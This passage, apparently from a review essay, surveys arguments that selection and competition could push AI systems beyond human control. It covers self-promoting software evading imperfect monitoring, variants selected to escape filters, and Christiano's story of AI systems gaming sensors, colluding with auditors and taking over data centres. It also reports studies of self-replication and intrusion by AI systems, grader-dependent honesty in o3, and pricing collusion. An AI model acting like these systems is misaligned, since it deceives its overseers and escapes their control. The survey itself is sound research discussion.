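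An observer could predict this outcome by assuming that the economy was trying to run as many machines as its electricity could support. The economy therefore has an as-if goal, even though nothing in it represents that goal and the software contains only a number. The outcome also withstands small disturbances. If someone introduced a few machines that prioritized making goods for people, those machines would disappear.

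### Why small mutations get through

Ely and Szentes think the most relevant case lies between these two, where buyers observe what a machine does, but imperfectly. Before buying a machine, a firm sees a noisy reading of how many machines its maker produced. Ely and Szentes prove that however precise the readings are, the only stable equilibrium is the one where people consume nothing, so even very precise readings are not nearly as useful as full transparency.

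To see why, suppose each reading is off by at most 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of an error falls linearly from a peak at zero error to nothing at 0.1. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its readings fall between 0.9 and 1.1, and any machine with a reading above 1.1 must be a mutant. Suppose also that buyers are as harsh as possible and scrap all the offspring of a machine they identify this way.

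| Extra copies the mutant makes | Chance of exposure | Copies that survive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |

Ordinary machines leave exactly one copy. Mutants that make 2% or more extra leave fewer than one on average and die out, but those that make 1% extra spread. Halving the size of a mutation halves its advantage but quarters its chance of exposure, so the advantage of a small enough mutation always outweighs the expected penalty.

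In the paper's notation, the average number of surviving copies is at least h × G(1 + a − h), where a is the largest possible error and G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. This lower bound equals 1 for an ordinary machine (h = 1). As h rises slightly above 1, the bound changes at the rate G(a) − g(a), where g is the density of the errors. G(a) is 1 because no error is larger than a. If the density falls continuously to zero at a, then g(a) is 0 and the rate is 1, the same as it would be without a penalty.

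The result depends on the errors tapering off smoothly. Suppose instead that all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely. A mutant with 1% extra copies is then exposed 5% of the time and leaves only 0.96 surviving copies on average. Mutants with fewer extra copies also leave less than one, so harsh enough buyers could contain them all. Errors that taper off are probably more realistic, but the theorem doesn't cover every possible imperfection.

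### How much depends on the assumptions

An equilibrium is unstable in this model if a mutant can invade it, however slowly. In the example with harsh buyers, the most successful mutant gains about 0.5% a generation and takes about 1,900 generations to go from one machine in a million to one in a hundred. With readings ten times as precise, the same spread takes about 184,000 generations. Better monitoring can therefore greatly delay an invasion but can't prevent it. If a generation is a year, both invasions are too slow to worry about. If software copies itself every hour, the first takes 11 weeks and the second takes 21 years.

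AI may also find useful changes faster than biological evolution does. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, and with evolution directed by intelligent agents. According to the paper, the abilities that make AI more powerful may also help it reach whatever a mistaken objective rewards sooner, without correcting the mistake. The number of random copying errors may therefore be a poor guide to how much time people have.

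The assumption of faithful inheritance matters even more. A self-promoting machine in the model passes its software to all its descendants, and nobody ever reinstalls the original. If owners reinstalled it on 1% of machines in each generation, the best mutant in the table would leave only about 0.995 copies (1.005 × 0.99), so it would die out too. Many owners of AI systems already get updates from a central developer. This protection would weaken if AI systems wrote the updates. Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI to train AI as a current example of machines producing machines.

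Buyers in the model also judge each machine by one reading and never compare machines that run the same software. They can't distinguish 1.01 copies from 1 with one reading, but the average of 10,000 readings would typically be wrong by only about 0.0004. A manufacturer who kept records by software version could therefore easily find the mutant version and recall it. A court could also make the seller pay for the damage. Ely and Szentes leave out recalls, liability and regulation because they want to know what prices alone can do.

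The machine-only equilibrium is rather fragile in one respect. Electricity and machines are both free there, so firms make no profit from producing machines that nobody wants, but they also have no reason to stop. A small charge for electricity would give them a reason, though it wouldn't keep mutants out of the efficient economy, where electricity already has a price. The people who own the electricity would also have a strong reason to turn it off, because they would have nothing to eat.

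The theorem also doesn't describe how an economy would get from one equilibrium to the other. Ely and Szentes consider only equilibria in which every firm uses the same kind of machine, so they don't rule out a lasting mixture of kinds. Their result is best read as showing that prices alone may fail to contain self-promoting software, even if people control the power supply and no machine deceives anyone.

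### Selfish machines

The year before, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had made a broader argument, without a formal model, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks expects natural selection to shape AI because companies will use many different AI systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that do well.

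He also expects it to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Imagine two programs that manage a warehouse equally well. The company can remove one in an afternoon, but the payroll and delivery schedule depend so heavily on the other that removing it would stop work for a month. The second is likely to last longer. Similarly, a system that will break the law if it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never will, and may earn more for its owner.

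Hendrycks contrasts this account with those in which a flaw in training gives a system the wrong aim, as in Christiano's story of a search that finds influence-seekers. He thinks those accounts rely on fragile mechanisms, whereas competition acts all the time. He considers some misalignment inevitable and thinks people have to keep it in check with many technical and social measures, since no single solution will end the competitive pressure. One careful developer can't end that pressure either if less careful ones can outcompete it.

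*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for not using a model, though both biology and economics are full of them. It asked for a model with two simple features: people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and they can write contracts that reward an AI for good work. The post also asked whether everyone wants to hire ruthless assistants, and its author said he didn't.

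Ely and Szentes's model has something like the first feature, since firms run whatever machines are profitable and consumers want only consumption goods. They show that this isn't enough if buyers can't see exactly what they are buying. The model lacks the second feature because its machines don't respond to rewards.

### Breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding also meets them, because dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and breeders choose which dogs have puppies. Breeders often wanted obedient dogs, and that is mostly what they got. So the outcome depends on which traits are selected, and Boudry and Friederich think AI could be selected for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market.

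Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from one or two parents and differ from them in small ways that nobody chose. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes because they have some idea of what the changes will do, and companies copy ideas from competitors, so a system may have dozens of "parents". Digital copying can also be almost error-free, and Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks doesn't explain whether variation would come from mistakes or from design.

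These points weaken Ely and Szentes's model as well as Hendrycks's argument. The model's mutants begin as copying errors, which an ordinary file check would catch. But variation can have other sources, such as further training by each owner. Companies that copy from one another can also copy a harmful trait along with a useful one. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that bacteria share genes for antibiotic resistance in much the same way.

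Boudry and Friederich argue convincingly against Hendrycks that the three conditions for natural selection don't determine which traits will spread, so they can't establish that AI will become selfish. But breeders select for what they can observe, so they can produce traits they didn't want. Rice farmers trying to get rid of barnyard grass have pulled it up by hand for centuries, and the plants that looked most like young rice survived. In some fields it is now hard to tell the two apart.

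People are also the breeders in Ely and Szentes's economy. They control the electricity, and nobody wants machines that promote themselves. Self-promotion spreads anyway, because each mutant is too similar to an ordinary machine for buyers to notice. So human control over reproduction isn't enough to prevent it. Breeders also need to detect unwanted traits and act before those traits spread.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They write that the danger to human societies could be grave if superintelligent systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

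### Evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels think this case may be getting closer. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026), they distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, as among wild animals, success is whatever leads to more copies. Small ecosystems of this kind have existed inside computers for decades. In Tierra, a simulated world where programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved that used other programs to reproduce, although nobody had designed them to.

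Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. People bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait helps an animal escape. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over animals. Boudry replies in a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that programmers have bred chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs are no harder to control than before. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a desire for power. It is less reassuring about AI agents in general, because a chess program can act only on the board, while an agent with access to its owner's accounts and servers can do much more.

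They also disagree about whether selection by many breeders is still husbandry. Developers may select for docility, but users can modify openly published models, advertisers may prefer versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may want versions that get past filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, who bred them for many different traits, and that a model bred for fraud does harm because a person wanted it to. This distinction matters for deciding whom to punish, but less to the victims. A fraudster is also unlikely to carefully track what else has changed in the model.

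The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how hard it can be to distinguish breeding from natural selection. It keeps an archive of programs that write code, picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version. Since the programs also get better at improving code, they improve the process that produces their successors. Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which programs have offspring, and that none of them reproduces outside the laboratory. He seems right about the system as it stands, though the programs could still acquire traits that the tests don't measure.

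Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base much of their case in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) on this last problem. As AI systems become more complex, people have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million tasks in a row without a failure. A new version may be ready long before the test is finished, and then testing has to start again.

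Boudry thinks that supposed deception by language models mostly comes from their ability to continue a story, and that developers train it away when they see it. This explanation doesn't fit very well with the experiments on o3, whose honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape it. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is a variant that a filter often misses. Each round, the filter removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the variants, and the survivors multiply back to the original number. The variant makes up 0.5% of the population after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same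 way. The variant doesn't need to be intelligent. The rabies virus, which has no brain, changes the behaviour of animals with complex brains.

Boudry accepts this argument but expects an arms race, not a catastrophe. People have fought computer viruses for decades, including some that alter their own code, and defenders have always caught up before every machine was infected. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. That seems plausible while defenders have more computing power and better models than the feral systems, but less plausible if the obedient and feral systems are versions of the same model.

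In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They say this behaviour didn't result from evolution but could allow evolution to begin. Evolution would also require the copies to differ in ways they passed on to their own copies, and to find enough computing power to keep going. Müller and colleagues argue that people shouldn't wait for proof when the possible damage is so large, and the HUN-REN Centre reports their main recommendation as centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close the danger is, but he agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal.

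A ban would need a definition, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model itself can do. One possible measure, suggested by Ely and Szentes's model, is how much the number of copies of a program next month depends on what the program does this month, and how much on a person who could decide otherwise.

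## Can an economy harm people when every AI does what its owner wants?

In Ely and Szentes's economy, some machines made extra copies of themselves instead of the goods people wanted. Suppose instead that every AI system is honest with its owner and has intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what she wants. The owners can still end up with an outcome that all of them dislike, because what one owner asks for can harm the rest.

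Suppose ten competing firms each have employees who check their AI systems' decisions. A firm that removes this oversight works faster, which is worth 3 units to its owner. But unsupervised systems raise the risk of a serious accident, such as the collapse of a payment network that all ten firms use. Each firm that removes its oversight therefore costs each of the ten owners, including its own, 1 unit.

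| Other firms that have removed oversight | Owner's result if her firm keeps it | Owner's result if her firm removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

An owner is better off by 2 if her firm removes its oversight, whatever the other firms do. If she asks her AI adviser what to do, a faithful adviser will tell her this, and the other nine advisers will tell their owners the same. The advice is honest and correct, but when all ten owners follow it, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending up 7 worse off than at the start.

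The harm is an externality, so a government could prevent it by charging firms more than 2 for removing oversight, as long as inspectors could tell which firms had removed it. Someone who owned all ten firms would keep the oversight even without the charge, because each removal would earn her 3 and cost her 10. An investor who owned a tenth of every firm would also want to keep it. But these owners would be careful only because the accident would hurt them. If it instead hurt people who owned no part of the firms, the owners would make more money by removing the oversight everywhere.

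*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, applies this reasoning to the companies that develop AI. Competition could keep everyone involved working even if they all recognised that they were risking human extinction and were willing to give up a lot of wealth to reduce the risk. An engineer who resigns expects the company to replace her. One reader objected that a chief executive is in a different position, since she decides what the company spends its money on. She does, but the owners in the ten-firm example also have full control of their firms, and it doesn't help them.

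### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch looks for what he calls *robust agent-agnostic processes*, or RAAPs, which tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. His first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different points. Keeping one friend away from the restaurant may even be easier by changing the whole group's mind than by changing his. Critch suspects that AI could be similar, and that changing the conditions under which all the systems and companies compete might be easier than fixing or shutting down one of them.

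The example is slightly misleading because everyone in the group wants to reach the restaurant, whereas nobody wants the result in Critch's main example, the *production web*.

The story begins when technology companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it decide faster and more cheaply, so their competitors have to use it too. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until as a group they can operate without other firms. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring an antitrust case against them, since such cases depend mainly on whether consumers benefit. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the factories too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't,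 such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story four times and changes who does what.

| Version | What software takes over first | How the firms escape control |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | They switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators few useful records |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate to keep up, and countries loosen their rules to attract the firms |
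| 1d | Deal-making | Automated organisations win people over with free houses and favourable news, and start covering the Earth with factories in the second year |

Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to the competitive pressure to produce that operates in all of them. If a process keeps recovering from disturbances, he expects to find a *control loop*, a feedback mechanism like a thermostat's. Suppose a bank insists that a person approve every large payment. Firms in a hurry take their business to a faster bank, and the first bank shrinks until it drops the rule. Someone who understands this loop can predict that banks will automate, even without knowing which will do so first. Automation is then a self-correcting tendency, and a regulator who forces one bank to keep its staff doesn't change the pressure on the others.

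Critch recommends that developers try to give every AI system strong preferences against sidelining people, and that governments and firms try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He admits that somebody still has to work out what level is tolerable. He also thinks some RAAPs are good, and supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which companies compete to supply regulation.

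He declines to call RAAPs agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to anyway, he suggests an informal definition under which a RAAP could count as an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and if it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. This definition doesn't require the process to represent a goal. The production web has at most an as-if goal, in that an observer could predict much of what it does by assuming it is trying to maximise production.

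Critch credits several earlier writers with similar ideas. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer was "Moloch", an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children. He used the name for situations where competition makes everyone give up something they value. Two years later he described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that operates without people and gradually stops serving them. For example, a mine could sell ore to a robot factory that sold its robots to the mine, and both could keep growing without any person ever using a robot.

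In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe used the term *structural risk* for dangers that come from the situation people and their machines are in, rather than from accidents or misuse. Critch illustrates this with two countries that deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation. One country's detection system raises a false alarm, and the war that follows kills everyone. In one version software launches the weapons, and in another officers launch them because they have orders to trust the system. Better detectors would make the war less likely, but a false alarm would be far less dangerous if the countries weren't threatening to annihilate each other.

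### Where would the profits go?

Christiano doubted that the AI systems in the production web were doing what their owners wanted. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate, trade with one another and reinvest most of what they earn. But he argued that an aligned firm can do all of that and still pay its shareholders or protect their water supply when they ask. He asked when such a firm would start using its resources against their wishes. He argued that competition explains why a society produces a great deal, but not what it does with the proceeds.

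Looking after people needn't make a firm uncompetitive, either. If most owners reinvest 99% of their returns and one reinvests 95%, her share of the economy falls by only about a third by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Christiano roughly estimated that it would fall by half. He thinks taxes and wars redistribute far more wealth than such small differences in saving.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Small errors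 can then add up. If the board would accept each decision with 99.99% probability, the chance that it would accept all of the next 10,000 is about 37%, assuming the errors are independent.

Christiano considers a system a standard example of *mis*alignment if it keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they want. He thinks the same of a system that takes someone's property and won't give it back when she asks. Another commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how hard the meetings are. The system was only slightly misaligned if a small team could correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if correcting it took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

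Critch seems right about how the story starts. A board that gives up its meetings to keep pace with competitors is in the same position as an owner in the ten-firm example, and its AI can be perfectly loyal. But competition among owners with loyal AIs isn't enough to explain the ending. An automated chief executive that lets its own shareholders run out of drinking water isn't serving them in any ordinary sense, and small errors don't explain why it would ignore their complaints.

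Critch also argued that people with simple aims might win. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares only about efficient business. This group makes its culture more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. The two groups of efficient businesses then cooperate with each other better than the original cultures do. Critch drew on Dai's argument that groups with the same values coordinate more easily. Christiano asked why the businesses would cooperate. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would lose money, and one that sold them would be doing what was best for Americans anyway. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but aligned firms could make the same deal.

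#### Would honest advisers help people reach agreements?

One commenter suggested that people could ask their aligned AI systems to design ways to cooperate, since an owner about to lose 7 would want to know how to avoid it. Carl Shulman similarly argued that AI advisers loyal enough not to hide a coming disaster would warn the leaders of the major powers, who would have strong reasons to stop it. He expected bargaining to be feasible because a few governments have authority over most of the AI industry.

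In the ten-firm example, an agreement to keep oversight would save each owner 7. Suppose nine owners have signed and the tenth asks her adviser whether to join. If she stays out and removes her firm's oversight, she gets 2 instead of 0, and the other nine get −1 each. They could threaten to cancel the agreement, but she has little reason to believe them, because cancelling would leave them with −7 each. Even four firms would gain from an agreement among themselves, because each would give up 3 and save 4. Each owner can therefore hope that others will sign without her. An honest adviser would tell her this, so loyal advice can also make an agreement harder to reach.

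Governments have an advantage over firms here because they can punish a company that refuses to join. Nobody has that power over countries, though a few very large countries may find it easier to deal with each other than hundreds of firms would. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests making an exception to the usual rule against cartels and letting existing AI companies collude to slow down. A commenter replied that any member would have a large incentive to cheat, and pointed out that governments had failed to agree not to build nuclear weapons. But governments have avoided using those weapons on each other since 1945, and Shulman prefers that comparison.

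Critch gave a probability of at least 10% that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He gave at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI power. Shulman thought that reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the danger. Another participant suggested that some danger might remain if leaders delegated military decisions to loyal AI systems that were bad at bargaining, because the systems could honestly recommend threats that later led to war. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much to systems that couldn't forecast the risk. The participant replied that leaders might trust them because they were good at other things.

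In April 2021, soon after Critch's story came out, Christiano also published one, which looks similar from the outside but in which alignment does fail. AI systems run factories and investment funds that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. Early scandals include an AI financial adviser putting its client into a Ponzi scheme and a factory's systems colluding with its auditors. People respond by adding sensors and penalising any system whose results later turn out to be false. This works for a long time, and most people live better than before. But each system has learned to produce outcomes that will *look* good to people afterwards. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and data centres, and the reports still show excellent results even though people are dead or powerless.

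Christiano says that every machine in this story is misaligned, and that none is trying to help people but failing because of how it interacts with the others. He considered the story pessimistic about how hard alignment is but optimistic about how competently society responds. He accepts that AI poses dangers besides misalignment, but thinks intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web. The two stories therefore suggest different research priorities, though neither man thinks the other's work is useless.

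### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another way people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. The title refers to the loss of human influence as institutions stop needing human labour, judgement and participation. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want today. People can push institutions in the direction they want, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

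The second reason is financial, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Suppose a government spends 10 on training a worker, which raises her lifetime earnings by 40. If it taxes earnings at 30%, it gets back 12, so the training pays for itself even if the government doesn't care about her. Now suppose AI does most of the work and the training raises her earnings by only 5. The government gets back 1.5. It may still pay for the training out of kindness or because voters demand it, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

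Governments have also needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run their offices. Culture has depended on people too, since people write songs and pass on beliefs. A belief that kills off its followers tends not to last. If AI systems produce most entertainment and news, and provide some companionship, ideas can spread without doing anyone much good.

Automation also weakens people's ability to influence companies through boycotts and strikes. A boycott matters less to a company that sells mostly to other automated companies, and a company without employees can't face a strike. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively. Managers and officials who keep people involved for those people's sake will be outcompeted by those who don't.

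People would try to use one institution to correct another. If wages fall, voters can ask the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. But this makes citizens rely more on the state just as it becomes less dependent on them. The companies can spend part of their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws help them grow further. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a problem in one institution can therefore weaken the others, until people can no longer reverse the change.

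They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to meet their own needs. Suppose the poorer half of a country earns a quarter of all wages and owns 2% of its capital. If wages are two-thirds of a national income of 100, this half receives about 17. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, and wages disappear. The poorer half now receives 20 out of 1,000, slightly more than before, but its share has fallen from about 17% to 2%. If the economy had grown only fivefold, its income would also have fallen, to 10.

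None of these steps requires an AI system to disobey its owner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Once AI sets the pace of work, people need more AI to keep up, and they lose the skills they would need to take over again. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from October 2026, illustrates the idea with a hammer manufacturer that can replace its line workers with robots and its office staff with AI agents. The owner may be making the right decision for her company each time.

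Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening people's ability to steer institutions. They also call for research on how to align whole societies as well as individual AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed their paper and agreed with its diagnosis, but wrote that he knew of no good solution and that every known option seemed horrible.

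### Who would own the machines?

The most direct reply is that people would still own the capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages, but finds the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated" because owners will still receive large incomes from their assets. Those incomes also give them influence, since what a market produces depends on who has the wealth. But the paper also notes that only a small fraction of people may own much capital. Capital ownership would therefore do more to keep the economy under human control than to protect most people.

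A defender of the disempowerment argument answered that it is hard to own a share of a whole economy. Suppose a saver owns a fund that invests in every company on the stock market. If those companies grow tenfold while the economy grows a hundredfold, because the fastest-growing AI companies stay private, she becomes ten times richer but her share of the economy falls by 90%. The defender also said that the convincing versions of the argument don't require misalignment, at least if "aligned" means doing roughly what the developer wants and approves of.

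Another critic pointed out that people today own the capital, understand the consequences of what their AI systems do, and can change how those systems use it. The critic agreed that if people lost one of these advantages, the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe would make it difficult to recover. But that feedback doesn't explain how people would lose any of them in the first place, which seems to be the weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Understanding is probably the most vulnerable of the three, because an owner can keep legal control of a company for years after she has stopped being able to judge its decisions.

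Redistribution could solve the problem of unequal ownership. In the country where the economy grew tenfold, a 10% tax on capital income would raise 100. Shared equally, this would give the poorer half 50, bringing their total after tax to 68, about four times what they had before AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, makes this argument in response to the worry about disempowerment, saying that governments can tax the corporations' assets and that people will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. It adds that without such corporations, most of the returns might go to a few technology companies.

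Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a right to vote is worth less when a government no longer depends on its voters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues that countries should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It compares a future state funded by AI revenue with today's *rentier states*, which get most of their income from resources such as oil, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on public services and jobs for citizens. Those two countries are better evidence that a state can look after people it doesn't need for revenue while giving them little say in how. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has kept both its welfare state and its elections, which fits the paper's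 advice to act early.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could retain control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anaesthetic, for instance, isn't controlling the surgeon, but she chose the operation and can sue if it goes wrong. By this standard, a fully automated economy would be a danger only if people could no longer get the results they wanted from it. But the patient relies on courts and medical boards run by people who understand surgery, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI would be doing those jobs too.

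*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts for adding social institutions to the usual technological story without saying enough about how those institutions work. The criticism seems fair. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that automation would weaken each institution's dependence on people, and that the effects would reinforce one another, but they don't show how strong the effects are. If each loss of influence in the economy or politics causes a further loss half as large in the other, the total is only twice the original loss. If each causes an equal or larger loss, the total keeps growing until people have no influence left.

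### When the strong stop buying from the weak

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that people could also become irrelevant to the AI economy through trade alone. In their model, each agent spends fixed shares of its money every round on its own products or other agents' products. It earns money only when somebody buys from it, and the total amount of money never changes. Agents care about how much they get per round in the long run.

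This makes buying from others more expensive than it looks, because the money may not come back. Suppose A gets 1 unit of value for each pound she spends on her own products and 1.5 for each pound she spends on B's, and that B spends everything with A. If A buys only from B, they each end up with half the money, and A gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 per round. If she buys only from herself, she ends up with all the money and gets 1. B's products would have to give her at least 2 per pound to match that. Cai and colleagues prove that two agents will trade in equilibrium only if each can at least double its value per pound by buying from the other.

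They then consider two powerful AI agents and two people, where either AI gives any buyer more per pound than either person does. The AI agents never buy from the people, since they get more from themselves or each other. So money a person spends with an AI never returns to either person, and someone who keeps buying from the AI agents eventually runs out of money. In every equilibrium the economy splits in two, and the AI agents contribute nothing to the people.

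The result depends heavily on several assumptions. The model includes no income apart from sales, so it leaves out the dividends that would return some of people's money if they owned shares in the AI companies. It also covers only the long run, so it can't represent a sick person who would gladly spend her last pound on a cure. Cai and colleagues leave discounting and a growing money supply to future work.

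Most importantly, the value of a pound's worth of each product is fixed, so people can't win customers by charging less. In ordinary trade theory, they can, and both sides can gain even if an AI is better at making everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 loaves or 100 shirts in an hour, and a person can make 1 loaf or 4 shirts. If she trades her shirts for half a loaf each, she gets 2 loaves for an hour's work instead of 1. The AI gives up half a loaf for each shirt, instead of the whole loaf it would forgo by making the shirt itself.

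But getting the four shirts from her saves the AI only 2 loaves, which it can make in 72 seconds. If dealing with her takes longer than that, perhaps because it has to explain the order and check her work, it will do better to make the shirts itself. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects such delays to keep people out of an economy that runs at machine speed, and thinks firms may come to regard employing a person as irresponsible. So the separation that Cai and colleagues describe could happen for a reason that isn't in their model.

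Separation wouldn't have to hurt anyone, because the two people in the model could keep trading with each other as they would have without AI. But they would still share a planet with the machines, and the machines' owners could outbid them for land and electricity.

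## What have experiments with groups of trading AI agents shown?

Cai and colleagues modelled traders as equations, but researchers have also let working AI systems set prices, compete for customers, pay one another and hold elections. In most of these experiments, each system had an ordinary task, such as earning money for one firm, and nobody gave the group an aim. The results are therefore evidence about whether a group can move steadily towards an outcome its members were never told to seek, and whether it returns to that outcome after someone interferes.

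### Programs that punish a price cut

The best-known experiment used programs much simpler than a language model. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market, with no instructions about cooperation. Each program used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each action is likely to be in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situations were the 225 possible pairs of prices from the previous round, so the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. The program usually chose the price with the highest entry, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the table based on the profit it earned.

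After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the profit firms make under competition and 100% is what a single owner of both firms could make, they typically earned between 70% and 90%.

The programs might have charged high prices because they had learned to keep prices high, or only because they hadn't discovered that undercutting was profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let it set its own prices again. The other program cut its price too, which generally made the first cut unprofitable. Over the next few rounds, both programs returned to roughly the old price. Programs that had never learned to compete wouldn't be expected to respond this way.

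The high price is a self-correcting tendency because each program responds to the other's last price in a way that restores it after a cut. The pair also comes fairly close to having an as-if goal, because assuming that they maximise their joint profit predicts their prices better than assuming that each does the best it can given the other's price. However, neither program's table has an entry for joint profit. If a regulator ordered one firm to cut its price for a day, the price would rise again. If the regulator wiped both tables, a long period of competition would probably follow.

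### Language models that set prices

Programs like these need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so real firms have had good reasons not to use them. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave them the same job in nearly the same market.

Two firms each had their own copy of GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 rounds. In each round the model saw up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes to itself. It couldn't contact the other firm, and nobody told it that its competitor was a machine. Its instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One version added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability", while the other instead included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead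 to more product sold". Neither suggested colluding or punishing anyone.

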